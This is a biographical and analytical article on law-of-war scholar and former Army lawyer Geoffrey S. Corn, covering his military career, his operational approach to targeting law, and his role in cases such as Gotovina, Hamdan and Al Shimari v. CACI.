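# Geoffrey S. Corn: Army lawyer and scholar of the law of war

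## Army career: from intelligence officer to senior law-of-war adviser

Geoffrey S. Corn is an American law professor and retired US Army lieutenant colonel who writes about the law of war. He holds the George R. Killam Jr. Chair of Criminal Law at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, where he directs the Center for Military Law and Policy. He served in the Army for about 21 years, first as an intelligence officer and then as a military lawyer, and spent another year as its senior civilian adviser on the law of war.

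Corn draws openly on his Army career when he argues that the law of war has to make sense to the people who plan and order attacks. He worked beside those people for years before he studied law. In September 2009 he testified about his training at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court in The Hague for crimes from the Balkan wars, where a Croatian general's lawyers had called him as an expert on the use of artillery. The transcript, ICTY (2009), is the fullest account of his Army years. In it, Corn acknowledged that he had never been an artillery officer and that his work on targeting had consisted of training and some planning for actual combat.

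### Military lawyers and the law of armed conflict

A judge advocate is a uniformed military lawyer. In the US Army, judge advocates belong to the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps, and soldiers usually call them "JAGs". They prosecute and defend soldiers at courts-martial (military criminal trials), help soldiers with private legal problems, and advise commanders on matters such as whether a planned attack would be lawful. The Judge Advocate General is the Army's most senior uniformed lawyer. The Navy and the Air Force each have their own Judge Advocate General.

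The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, is the international law on how the parties to a war may fight and how they must treat people in their power. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. It also includes customary rules, which states follow because they regard them as binding.

Three duties under the law of war bear directly on attacks. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. Precautions require a force to take feasible steps before and during an attack to reduce the risk to civilians, such as checking the target again or choosing a smaller weapon. A commander who wants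 to shell a headquarters in the middle of a town must therefore consider whether the building really is a headquarters, how many people live around it, and whether fewer of them would be there at another hour.

### Enlistment and Panama

Corn earned a history degree from Hartwick College in Oneonta, New York, in 1983 and had no strong wish to become a lawyer. He told Ramsey (2022), in *Saluting Our Veterans*, that a summer at Citibank had put him off business and that a neighbour, a Navy reserve officer, advised him to join the military for a while and learn to lead. He chose the Army's Officer Candidate School, which required candidates to enlist first. He completed ten weeks of basic training as a private first class and 14 weeks at the school in Fort Benning, Georgia, and received his commission on 1 June 1984. (The ICTY transcript has him enlisting in 1993, an obvious slip for 1983.)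 He said that starting in the lower ranks affected how he later treated junior soldiers, who often had no idea that the law could serve their interests.

The Army then sent him to Fort Huachuca, Arizona, for six months of training in tactical intelligence. In 1984, an experienced interrogator, who was not a lawyer, taught the new officers to judge their treatment of prisoners by asking whether they would think it improper if the enemy did the same to one of their own subordinates. Almost thirty years later, Corn (2013) still used that test in *Expert Report of Geoffrey S. Corn*, written for a lawsuit by former detainees of Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

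Corn's first posting was Panama, where he served until 1988 as a tactical intelligence officer, whose job is to tell a commander where the enemy is and what it will probably do next. He worked first as an assistant in an infantry brigade and then as the intelligence staff officer of a paratroop battalion, the 1st Battalion of the 508th Parachute Infantry Regiment. During those years, the exposure of corruption in General Manuel Noriega's regime threw the country into crisis, and the battalion carried out some hostile security operations against Panamanian forces. The United States invaded in December 1989, after Corn had left.

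Much of the job involved targeting. A unit's fire support officer plans its artillery and other supporting fire and relies on the intelligence officer for information about targets. Corn told the ICTY that the two were in constant contact while preparing for operations and during exercises with foreign forces across Central and South America. His battalion commander, a decorated Vietnam veteran, asked only that he come to work each day expecting a war the next day. Corn now repeats this advice to law students as a lesson about preparing for clients they have not yet met.

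### Law school at the third attempt

While still an officer candidate, Corn had heard of the Army's funded legal education programme, which pays for a few serving officers to go to law school and become judge advocates. He applied from Panama, and the selection board turned him down two years running. He recalled that the Army took 10 to 12 of about 1,000 applicants each year, and that roughly 70 per cent of those chosen came from the military academy at West Point and the rest from officer training at universities. The senior Army lawyer in Panama, who had written his recommendations, doubted that the board would ever pick someone from Officer Candidate School.

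In the autumn of 1988, with one year of eligibility left, Corn was back at Fort Huachuca, learning to analyse reconnaissance imagery. He applied again without much hope. The senior lawyer there had never met him but knew the lawyer in Panama, and proposed that the two lawyers write a joint recommendation. Corn's file also included a line from his battalion commander crediting him with intelligence support to combat operations, which was unusual for a peacetime officer. This time the board accepted him, and Corn thinks that line may have made the difference.

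The Army paid for Corn's three years at George Washington University in exchange for six years of service afterwards. He received his law degree (J.D.) in 1992, ranking tenth in a class of 415. He has said that intelligence work prepared him well for law. A trial lawyer has to predict the other side's case, much as an intelligence officer tries to predict the enemy's course of action.

### Prosecutor, teacher and adviser in Europe

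After the introductory course for new judge advocates, Corn joined the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in January 1993. He spent four months giving soldiers ordinary legal help, then became chief of criminal law, the division's head prosecutor. According to his 2022 curriculum vitae, Texas Tech University's *Geoffrey Steven Corn*, he supervised seven active-duty prosecutors, three reservists and ten paralegals in a military community of about 24,000 people, and personally prosecuted more than 60 felony-level cases. The version attached to his 2013 report lists more than 50. The 2022 CV also gives two end dates for the job, May 1996 and May 1997. The earlier date must be right, since he was a full-time student again by the end of 1996.

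At Fort Campbell he also returned to targeting, as legal adviser to the division's 3rd Brigade. He advised its commander and staff on whether they could lawfully use their weapons as they proposed. He attended the same kind of meeting as he had in Panama, but now as the lawyer, and he told the ICTY that his understanding of fire support grew in this role.

In 1996 Corn entered the master's programme at the Army's law school, the Judge Advocate General's School in Charlottesville, Virginia. He finished first in his class with an LL.M. in 1997 and stayed until June 2000 to teach international law and operational law, which is the law that affects military operations from day to day. The school made its students learn what artillery and other supporting weapons can do, because Corn and his colleagues wanted them to know the setting in which they would apply the rules. His later textbooks follow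 the same principle. He also helped to write the school's teaching material. *Law of War Workshop Deskbook* (Bill, Corn and colleagues, 2000) lists him, then a major, among its seven contributing authors.

The Army next sent him to its Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, for a ten-month course in running operations, designed for mid-career officers rather than for lawyers. By his account, only about 15 of the roughly 1,100 officers who attended each year were judge advocates.

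Corn moved to Heidelberg, Germany, in June 2001 as chief of international law for US Army Europe. His division checked that military plans and orders complied with the law and dealt with the NATO agreement on the legal status of troops stationed abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it spent more of its time on preparations for Afghanistan and then Iraq. It also helped train the judge advocates who would join the invasion of Iraq with the Army's V Corps, which had its headquarters across the street.

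His office also supported American military lawyers in Bosnia and Kosovo. He testified that about 90 per cent of that effort went into detention operations in Kosovo, so he was familiar with detention issues well before they became a national scandal. Fiscal law, the rules on which funds a commander may spend and on what, also caused regular problems.

From July 2003 to July 2004 Corn was a regional defense counsel. He supervised about 15 defense lawyers and 10 paralegals for Army personnel in the western United States, Alaska and Hawaii, and represented some of the accused himself. He also gave expert help to the military lawyers the Pentagon had assigned to defend Guantánamo Bay detainees before military commissions, the special tribunals for terrorism suspects. When he talks to students about moral courage, one of his examples is a military lawyer who comes home from fighting insurgents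 in Iraq and two days later has to defend a Guantánamo detainee. He does not say whether he has a particular colleague in mind.

### Special Assistant for Law of War Matters

Corn's last Army job was a civilian post as chief of the Law of War Branch in the Office of The Judge Advocate General and Special Assistant to The Judge Advocate General for Law of War Matters. He told the ICTY that the holder of the post was, in practice, the Army's senior expert on the law of war.

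His 2013 report dates the appointment from 27 July 2004 to 15 July 2005. One entry in the 2022 CV places the Law of War Branch in 2003–2004, but a second gives August 2004 to July 2005. The later dates are sound, because the same CV has him running defence services in the west in 2003–2004. Corn testified that he officially retired from active duty on 1 November 2004 and then took the civilian post, three months after the start date in the report. Officers often use up saved leave before their official retirement date and may begin a civilian government job during it. That would reconcile the two accounts, but neither mentions leave.

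The civilian year also explains why some biographies give him 21 years of service and others 22. Lawfare's *Geoffrey S. Corn* and an early note in World Politics Review credit him with 22 years in the Army. Texas Tech University's faculty profile, *Geoffrey S. Corn*, and a biography from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces list 21 years as an officer and a final year as a civilian. He was actually an officer for a little over 20 years, and the figure of 21 includes his time as an enlisted man.

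The branch handled the law-of-war advice that The Judge Advocate General gave to Army units, the Defense Department, the joint commands that run American operations, other government agencies and allied countries. Corn supervised the active-duty and reserve staff who did this work. He also made sure lower commands got timely answers, and he shared his expertise with the Army's law school.

W. Hays Parks, a former Marine lawyer, also served as Special Assistant, from July 1979 to August 2003. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks* (2021), a memoir by his friend Gary Solis, describes him negotiating for the United States in Geneva, Vienna and The Hague. *Modern Law of Warfare Instituted During the Civil War* (Gilmore, 2003) reports on a press briefing that Parks gave at the Pentagon during the invasion of Iraq. His favourite part of the job was the weapons review, the legal check of a new weapon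 before soldiers use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to conduct such reviews. The United States has not joined it but runs its own review programme.

One of the reviews Parks wrote at this desk later settled a dispute in Iraq over a rifle bullet with a tiny opening in the nose, which improves accuracy at long range. To an untrained eye, the bullet looks like a hollow-point, a type that Solis describes as prohibited under a 1907 treaty because of the injury it causes. Parks found the open-tip round lawful. In 2006 an ammunition technician in Iraq noticed the opening and refused to issue the rounds to an American sniper. Sending the command a copy of the review settled the matter in less than a day.

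Southwestern Law School's *Michael W. Meier* (2020), a biography of a later Special Assistant, also lists weapons reviews, a seat on the Defense Department's Law of War Working Group, and help with detainee and prisoner-of-war affairs. Corn's CV does not mention weapons reviews, but the office very likely did them during his year there, since it did them before and after.

Detention was the most urgent subject when Corn arrived, three months after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public in April 2004. Investigations and hearings continued throughout his time in the post, and *Senate Hearing 109-471* (2005) covers several of them. In March 2005, Vice Admiral Albert Church testified to senators about the Pentagon's review of its detention operations and interrogation techniques. On 13 July, two days before Corn left, senators questioned the head of US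 Southern Command and two investigating officers about the FBI's allegations of abuse at Guantánamo.

The Army's law school in Charlottesville was leading an effort to bring interrogator training into line with the law. *Improving the Fighting Position* (Kantwill, Holdaway and Corn, 2006), a practical guide summarising that effort, had first appeared in July 2005 in *The Army Lawyer*, the JAG Corps' professional journal. The same issue carried two more articles by Corn, one on international agreements and one on the protection of cultural property.

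These articles are the clearest evidence of what he worked on that year. His own accounts of the post describe its duties but do not mention any memorandum on interrogation, any detainee's case or any weapon he ruled on, so they do not show how much he influenced detention policy. He published his opinions about Abu Ghraib, including his emphasis on responsible command, after he had left the government.

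He had expected to stay in the post much longer. About halfway through the year, the South Texas College of Law in Houston offered him a full-time professorship. He called the choice difficult, but accepted because he thought the chance might not come again, and moved to Houston that summer.

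## Teaching, textbooks and the operational approach to the law of war

Corn taught at South Texas College of Law Houston for 17 years, starting as an assistant professor in 2005. His CV from Texas Tech University lists promotions to associate professor in 2008 and full professor in 2011. He then held the Vinson & Elkins professorship from 2017 and the Gary A. Kuiper professorship of national security from 2020. The Student Bar Association gave him its teaching award 15 times between 2006 and 2022.

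In the summer of 2022 he moved to Texas Tech, where he teaches criminal law, criminal procedure, national security law and the law of war. He told Ramsey that he wants students to think of the law as a weapon system, which is useless to a coward and can do harm if the person using it is careless or dishonest. Much of his writing is about American police searches and interrogations, and he has applied ideas from that field to the law of targeting.

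Texas Tech founded the Center for Military Law and Policy in November 2004, while Corn was still advising the Army. Several members of the law faculty had been military lawyers, and the press was giving military justice unusual attention because of Abu Ghraib, sexual assault in the ranks and the abuse of recruits. According to Texas Tech University School of Law's *Center for Military Law and Policy*, the first director, Richard Rosen, wanted to bring "credibility and a scholarly discussion" to debates about military law rather than create a civilian training school.

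The Center supports research, hosts discussions and tells students about careers in the field. It also holds an annual day-and-a-half workshop for scholars and practitioners. According to Texas Tech University School of Law's *Center for Military Law and Policy Hosts Annual Scholars Conference* (2026), the 2026 workshop covered attacks on shipping in international straits, deception using AI, the war crime of starving civilians, and the role of mental health in proportionality judgments. Corn led the Center at the time, and it still listed him as director in December 2026.

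Texas Tech University's *Advisory Group* lists 20 people who help set the Center's direction, several of them Corn's co-authors. All but three have a military background. One of the exceptions, Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, spent seven years as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

### The operational approach

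The operational approach explains and judges the law of armed conflict through the way military forces plan and carry out operations. A lawyer using it starts with a decision a commander has to make. The lawyer considers the commander's knowledge, goal and available weapons, then works out what each legal rule requires at that point. Operational law, which Corn had taught in Charlottesville, is broader. *Operational Law*, an article on Army legal practice, counts even contracts, claims and courts-martial as part of it.

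Corn and a fellow Army lawyer, Gary P. Corn, set out the approach in "The Law of Operational Targeting" (*Texas International Law Journal*, Volume 47, Issue 2, 2012). The two are easy to confuse, since both have degrees from George Washington University and the Army's law school. Gary Corn served for 26 years, the last five as the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. According to American University's *Gary Corn*, he now directs its programme on technology, law and security.

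The two Corns want commanders to be able to apply the law without a lawyer beside them. Most fighting takes place in small units that rarely have a lawyer nearby. Soldiers often have only seconds to decide, so they depend on simplified rules they can practise beforehand. The Corns also fear that soldiers will stop respecting rules that contradict what they know about fighting. Even when a lawyer is present, he only advises, and the commander remains responsible for the decision to shoot.

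Military planners treat targeting as a cycle in which they identify possible targets, choose among them, select weapons and tactics, carry out the attack and assess the result. Legal duties arise during this cycle. Suppose a brigade commander wants to cut off the enemy's communications before his infantry moves in, and his intelligence officer reports radio traffic and military vehicles at the town hall, suggesting an enemy headquarters. A town hall is normally a civilian building. The commander may attack it only if its present use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and putting it out of action would bring a definite military advantage. If the enemy staff moved out last night, the building may no longer meet that test.

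The commander next decides what effect he needs. Silencing the radios for six hours may be enough, and that could take fewer shells than demolishing the building. His artillery officer compares the available weapons, and the duty of precautions applies to that choice. A more accurate gun, or an attack at night when the offices next door are empty, may reduce the danger to civilians without giving up the advantage. The commander then weighs the civilian harm he still expects against the advantage. If an observer reports during the shelling that a crowd has taken shelter next door, he has to weigh the two again and stop if the expected harm has become excessive. Afterwards his staff checks whether the radios have gone quiet. A second attack would need a new decision, because the headquarters may have moved.

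In *The Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities*, Corn (2018) repeated his view that the duty to take precautions fits military instinct better than the "more amorphous proportionality rule". A gunner knows how to check a target again, but has no common scale for comparing civilian lives with the value of a hill. Corn has not abandoned proportionality, however. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The utility and limits of the proportionality rule* introduces his later article, "Proportionality: Can't Live With It But Can't Live Without It", which grew out of a discussion of the two duties at the Naval War College.

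Lawyers who work inside an army may come to read the law in the army's favour. Modirzadeh (2025) studied how American military lawyers are preparing for large-scale war and found that institutional culture, professional memory and perceived strategic necessity shape their interpretations, alongside treaties and custom. Corn had answered a related worry years earlier, when some readers feared that an Army manual on reducing civilian casualties would make the law look flexible by emphasising strategic benefits. He replied in *Geoffrey Corn Weighs in On Civilian Harm Mitigation* that commanders may adjust doctrine but know that they cannot adjust their legal duties.

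That works for a plain rule such as the ban on attacking civilians. It is less reassuring where the duty depends on words like "feasible" and "excessive", because a commander's sense of what is practical then affects what the law requires of him.

### The textbooks

*The Law of Armed Conflict: An Operational Approach* is a textbook for law students. Corn was its editor and lead author, and he wrote it with Victor Hansen, Richard Jackson, Chris Jenks, Eric Talbot Jensen and James Schoettler, all former Army lawyers. A second edition came out in 2019. Jenks has since become the JAG Corps' senior law-of-war adviser, much the same role Corn had in 2004.

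Hansen, Jackson, Jensen and Schoettler also contributed to *The War on Terror and the Laws of War: A Military Perspective*, which reached its second edition in 2014. It explains how rules written largely for wars between states apply to the targeting, detention and trial of suspected terrorists. *U.S. Military Operations: Law, Policy, and Practice* (2016) covers more of a military lawyer's daily work and suits practitioners better than beginners. Corn edited it with Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, and Shane Reeves, an Army lawyer who taught at West Point.

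*The Law in War: A Concise Overview*, first published in 2018, is the shortest introduction to the subject, and its authors have the most varied backgrounds. The bookseller Abbey's describes Ken Watkin as a former Judge Advocate General of the Canadian Forces, and Jamie Williamson as a lawyer who worked for the ICRC and for international criminal tribunals. Corn's other co-authors are mostly Americans who once advised commanders. They know first-hand how commanders' decisions are made, but students who want a sceptical view of military lawyering will need other books too.

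### What a reasonable commander could know

Corn holds that a court should judge an attack by the information available to the commander when he ordered it. The test is still objective, because the court asks whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same decision on that information. A commander cannot protect himself by ignoring reports, since the court will treat him as knowing what they contained. American judges at Nuremberg had already applied this idea in the Hostage Case of 1948, when they assessed a German general's actions by the facts as they had appeared to him at the time.

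The treaties do not specify how much information makes a decision reasonable. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn (2012) saw this gap as a problem. Two commanders with the same intelligence may reach opposite conclusions, and a legal adviser who thinks the evidence is thin has no agreed standard to cite. A judge may later substitute his own instinct for the commander's.

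Corn based his remedy on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court requires police to have more evidence for more serious intrusions. An officer needs less evidence to briefly stop and pat down a suspect than to search a house. Corn proposed a similar scale for attacks, requiring more evidence as the danger of a mistaken killing rises.

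| Target | Standard of proof | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops, equipment or bases, with few civilians present | Reasonable suspicion | At least one specific fact to support a judgment based on experience |
| A normally civilian building, object or place | Probable cause | Facts showing a fair probability that it is militarily significant |
| An apparent civilian in an area of active combat | Preponderance of the evidence | Enough to make it more likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in the fighting |
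| An apparent civilian outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Information that leaves membership of an enemy force as the only clear conclusion |

Under this scale, a hunch alone never justifies an attack. But the lowest standard allows artillery to fire at places where nobody has seen the enemy, such as a likely gun position or a road junction on the enemy's probable route. Armies work out these targets from the terrain and the enemy's known habits. Corn kept the standard low partly to preserve this practice, because a stricter one would push commanders to confirm that the enemy was there.

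The standard for buildings, a fair probability, is the hardest to defend because it can be less than an even chance. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must presume, in case of doubt, that a house or school is not serving the enemy's military action, and under the ICRC's commentary they must be certain that it holds enemy fighters or military objects. Corn rightly objects that the commentary never explains how much information amounts to certainty, but certainty in any ordinary sense takes more than a fair probability.

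Under his scale, an attack on an apartment building also requires less evidence than an attack on one person, though the building may be full of families. Corn replies that a commander who has identified the building as a military target must still consider whether the harm to the residents would be excessive. This protects them properly only if the commander also discounts the expected advantage for the chance that no enemy fighters are inside.

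The scholars Radsan and Murphy had proposed requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt for targeted killings. Corn rejected that standard as too vague and too closely tied to the courtroom. His own highest standard, clear and convincing evidence, is closer to theirs than its name suggests, because he says the evidence must exclude any explanation in which the target is not an enemy fighter. Earlier in the article, he describes proof beyond a reasonable doubt in nearly the same words, and he cites the same page of a 1983 military appeal for both standards.

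He meant the scale to guide commanders before an attack and judges after it. Nasu (2025) doubts that the two tasks have so much in common. He distinguishes the operational application of the law, in which training and responsible command build the rules into the conduct of operations, from the adjudicative application, in which outsiders evaluate what happened, and writes that each follows its own logic. A shared standard would at least have judges and commanders answer the same question. Judges would still need to understand what the information meant to a soldier, so Corn wants courts to consult military experts, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's summary of one of his opinion pieces.

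### Killing or capturing an enemy fighter

Corn also defends the rule that soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying to capture them. They may not attack a fighter who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, that covers a person who is in the power of the opposing side, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness. In each case, the person must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape.

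Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, challenged the usual reading in "The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants" (2013). He accepts that soldiers may generally kill enemy fighters because of their status, whether or not they pose a threat at that moment. But he makes an exception when soldiers can stop an enemy with less force and without significant risk to themselves. They should then capture him rather than wound him if possible, or wound him rather than kill him.

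The treaties support this argument. Article 41 lists being in an enemy's power separately from surrender and injury, which suggests that a person can qualify for protection without either. An unarmed soldier surrounded by a patrol in a locked room could be in the patrol's power before he surrenders. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, one of the first treaties on weapons, states that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling enemy soldiers is enough to do this. Killing a soldier who could safely be captured weakens the enemy no more than capturing him would.

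Goodman's position had other support. Guidance from the ICRC in 2008 favoured capture over killing where feasible, although Hays Parks, Corn's predecessor as the Army's law-of-war adviser, criticised that part as "legally incorrect". Israel's High Court ruled in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that civilians taking part in hostilities could be attacked only if no less harmful means was available. The ruling supports Goodman less than it may appear to, because the judges were discussing civilians who had lost their protection, not the soldiers of an enemy army.

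Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) replied at length in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*. Three of the four had a combined 62 years of military experience. They argue that an army fights the enemy as an organised body, so a soldier need not decide whether each opponent is dangerous at that moment. They read Article 41 as covering fighters whom wounds, sickness or capture have taken out of action, and they put the burden of surrendering on anyone who can still fight. They also stress that Additional Protocol I, in their view the most humanitarian treaty on the subject, contains no duty to use the least harmful means against fighters; its proportionality rule protects civilians.

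Corn and his co-authors make the practical objection that a soldier who had to consider capture first might hesitate and die. American soldiers learn to fire three-round bursts at the centre of the body, because a wounded enemy may go on shooting. Armies would also find the new duty hard to teach and enforce. The objection is persuasive for a firefight, but Goodman's exception would seldom apply there, since capture would seldom be safe. It is weaker for a raid that officers have planned for weeks. Corn and his co-authors deny that decisions made from a distance are easy, but the difficulty of deciding to kill does not show that capture was impossible.

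The two sides also disagree about military necessity. The Army manual quoted in the article limits it to measures "indispensable" for defeating the enemy, and killing a man whom soldiers could safely capture hardly seems indispensable. Corn and his colleagues can answer that the test applies to defeating the enemy force as a whole, not to each death.

Corn and his co-authors have the better case on the law as states have written it. Jens Ohlin and Beth Van Schaack, two scholars they cite, also found no express duty to capture enemy combatants. Goodman's strongest argument rests on the phrase "in the power of an adverse Party", which Article 41 does not define. Corn and his co-authors acknowledge that their reading allows soldiers to kill, as a first resort, a person who poses little or no threat at that moment.

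## Judging commanders and soldiers: court cases, Gaza and Iran

### Gotovina and the shelling of Knin

Corn went to The Hague in 2009 for *Prosecutor v. Gotovina*, a case that centered on an artillery attack on the town of Knin. In August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to recover the Krajina, a region that rebel Serbs had held since 1991. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the offensive. Over a day and a half, his artillery fired about 900 shells and rockets at Knin, the rebels' capital, and most of the region's Serbs fled.

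Prosecutors argued that Croatia's leaders wanted the Serbs gone and used the shelling to frighten them away. The rebel army had its headquarters and barracks in Knin, so Gotovina could lawfully fire at parts of the town. The judges had to decide whether he had aimed at those parts or at the town as a whole. His written order told the artillery to put Knin and four other towns under fire, and the prosecution took it literally. Gotovina's artillery chief testified that the gunners understood it to mean the military targets they had already selected.

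Gotovina's lawyers asked Corn whether this use of artillery was lawful, and he said it was, on the facts they gave him. Fire that keeps staff officers in the cellar or cuts their telephone lines can stop them from directing a defence, and shelling at intervals over many hours may do the same. People living nearby could easily take such fire for random bombardment.

On 15 April 2011 the trial chamber convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. The judges relied heavily on where the shells had landed. If a shell fell within 200 metres of a known military target, they assumed the gunners had been aiming at it. They treated shells that fell farther away as evidence that Croatian forces had attacked the towns themselves. They also found it disproportionate to shell an apartment building where the Serb leader Milan Martić lived, because the guns had little chance of hitting him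 and many civilians were close by. The unlawful shelling was central to their finding that Gotovina had joined a criminal plan to expel the Serbs.

The 200-metre test had a serious technical flaw because it applied a single distance to every weapon. How far a shell strays depends on the weapon, the range and the weather, and a rocket launcher scatters its fire more widely than a gun. The judges adopted the test despite hearing testimony about such factors, and no witness had proposed 200 metres.

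In January 2012 Corn and 11 other experts in military law, including two former Judge Advocates General of the Army, asked the appeals chamber to accept a brief criticising the judgment. They objected that the trial judges had inferred the commander's intent from the impact sites, and they warned that armies could not meet the standard of accuracy the judges had applied. The appeals chamber refused to admit the brief. Corn's signature was an obvious problem because he had already testified for one of the men appealing.

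All five appeals judges nevertheless agreed with the experts about the test, holding that the trial chamber had been wrong to adopt 200 metres without evidence to support it. They split over the consequences of that error, and on 16 November 2012 a majority of three acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant Mladen Markač. The majority reasoned that without the test, the impact sites no longer proved an unlawful attack, because some distant shells might have been aimed at moving military vehicles or might have gone astray. They also overturned the finding of a criminal plan, because it depended on the finding that the shelling was unlawful.

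Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. Agius thought the majority had treated the 200-metre test as if the whole case depended on it, then assessed the other evidence piece by piece instead of together. About 900 projectiles had fallen on a town that was offering no resistance. Pocar thought the acquittal contradicted "any sense of justice" and complained that the majority had rejected the trial chamber's standard without saying what the right one was.

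Pocar's complaint also matters for Corn's argument, because the majority held only that the prosecution had failed to prove the shelling unlawful. They did not hold that a reasonable commander could have ordered it, and they gave later courts no better way to assess artillery fire. Corn returned to the problem in a 2014 book chapter on bringing "military realities" into war-crimes trials, which is listed in his Texas Tech University CV.

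### Hamdan and the conflict with al-Qaeda

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver, was at the centre of a dispute over whether the law of war applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The Bush administration treated the conflict as a war when it claimed the power to detain al-Qaeda members and try them before military commissions, but it maintained that the Geneva Conventions did not protect them. The full Conventions cover wars between states, and al-Qaeda was not a state. Common Article 3, a short set of minimum protections that appears in all four Conventions, covers conflicts "not of an international character", which government lawyers took to mean civil wars inside one country.

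In June 2006 the Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. It held that Common Article 3 covered any conflict that was not between states, even one that crossed borders, and that the commissions violated both American military law and the article's requirement of a regularly constituted court. Congress then passed a new statute to authorise them.

Corn published several articles on the case. His main proposal, which differed from the Court's solution, was that lawyers should recognise a third category, a "transnational" armed conflict between a state and an armed group operating across borders. Common Article 3 protects prisoners and regulates trials, but it contains no rules on choosing targets. Corn argued that once a state sends its forces to attack people because they belong to an enemy group, the basic rules on attacks must apply as well, so a government could not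 use wartime powers without accepting the duties that come with them. He looked to the rules of engagement (a force's instructions on when it may shoot) for evidence that a state was really fighting a war.

The proposal closes a gap, but human rights lawyers have reason to be wary of it. If a state's own orders to its troops help show that a war exists, the state has considerable control over when it may kill under the rules of war instead of the stricter rules for police.

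Hamdan's lawyers called Corn as an expert witness at Guantánamo in December 2007, when a military judge was deciding whether the new commission could try their client. The judge ruled that it could. In August 2008 the commission convicted Hamdan of providing material support for terrorism but acquitted him of conspiracy. His sentence left him only a few months to serve. A federal appeals court threw out the conviction in 2012, because material support had not been a war crime when he gave it.

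### Abu Ghraib and the duty of humane treatment

Corn's 2013 expert report in *Al Shimari v. CACI* dealt with a rule that leaves commanders no discretion. He wrote it for former Abu Ghraib detainees who had sued CACI, a company that supplied interrogators to the prison, for its part in their mistreatment. Their lawyers paid him $350 an hour for about five hours' work. He based his opinion on the detainees' complaint and their written answers to CACI's questions.

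He concluded that the detaining forces had an absolute duty to treat prisoners humanely. Military necessity could not excuse a breach, because it justifies only measures that international law does not otherwise forbid. The conditions of detention could vary, since soldiers who have just taken a prisoner in a firefight cannot offer him what a permanent camp can. But they may not abuse or humiliate him at any stage, whatever he did before his capture and whatever his legal status. Corn wrote that the treatment the four men described "unquestionably" violated this duty, and that such a violation was probably a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, a crime that states must prosecute.

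He also tried to explain why soldiers break such a plain rule. Armies teach recruits to overcome their reluctance to kill, partly by having them fire at silhouettes and encouraging them to see an enemy instead of a man. After a capture, the same soldiers must immediately treat that enemy as a human being again. Corn thought they could do this reliably only with thorough training and close supervision.

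The report was of limited help to the plaintiffs. Their lawsuit depended on connecting CACI to the abuse, but Corn had assessed their accounts as given and had not investigated who did what in the prison. Federal judges dismissed the case and revived it more than once, and a first jury deadlocked in 2024. In November 2024 a second jury in Virginia found CACI liable and awarded the three remaining plaintiffs $42 million, and CACI appealed.

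### Gaza

Corn is a distinguished fellow at the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel. JINSA worked with groups of retired American generals and admirals to produce assessments of the 2014 and 2021 wars in Gaza, and Corn was the legal expert.

Both assessments found that Israeli forces generally complied with the law of war and often took more care than it required, for example by telephoning residents before striking a building. Both also accused Hamas of placing rockets and command posts among civilians and then using the resulting deaths to turn opinion against Israel. The assessment of the 2014 war also warned the United States against treating Israel's extra precautions as legal duties, since other armies might not be able to match them in a larger war.

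A United Nations commission of inquiry came to very different conclusions about the 2014 war. In its June 2015 report, it counted 2,251 Palestinian dead, 1,462 of them civilians, and said that both sides might have committed war crimes. In many of the strikes on homes that it examined, it found little or no sign of a military target. Its most damaging criticism was that Israeli leaders kept bombing residential buildings after the effect on families had become clear, which the commission thought might reflect a policy approved at the highest level.

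That criticism holds even under Corn's own standard. A commander may be able to defend the first strike by what he knew when he ordered it, but by the twentieth he also knows the results of the earlier ones. Israel refused to cooperate with the commission, so the UN investigators often did not know why it had chosen a target. JINSA's retired officers knew much more about Israeli procedures. But good procedures do not prove that a particular strike was lawful, and JINSA's support for Israel is another reason to check its conclusions against other evidence.

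### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during classes. Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out what investigators and journalists had pieced together by late March. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained its own fence, public entrances and brightly painted walls. Commercial satellite images showed the change, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly used that entry to set the coordinates without checking it against newer images.

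On 2 April more than 100 American experts in international law published an open letter about the war (Just Security, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, 2026). They wrote that the strike on the school probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. One signatory, Daniel Maurer, is an adviser to Corn's centre at Texas Tech.

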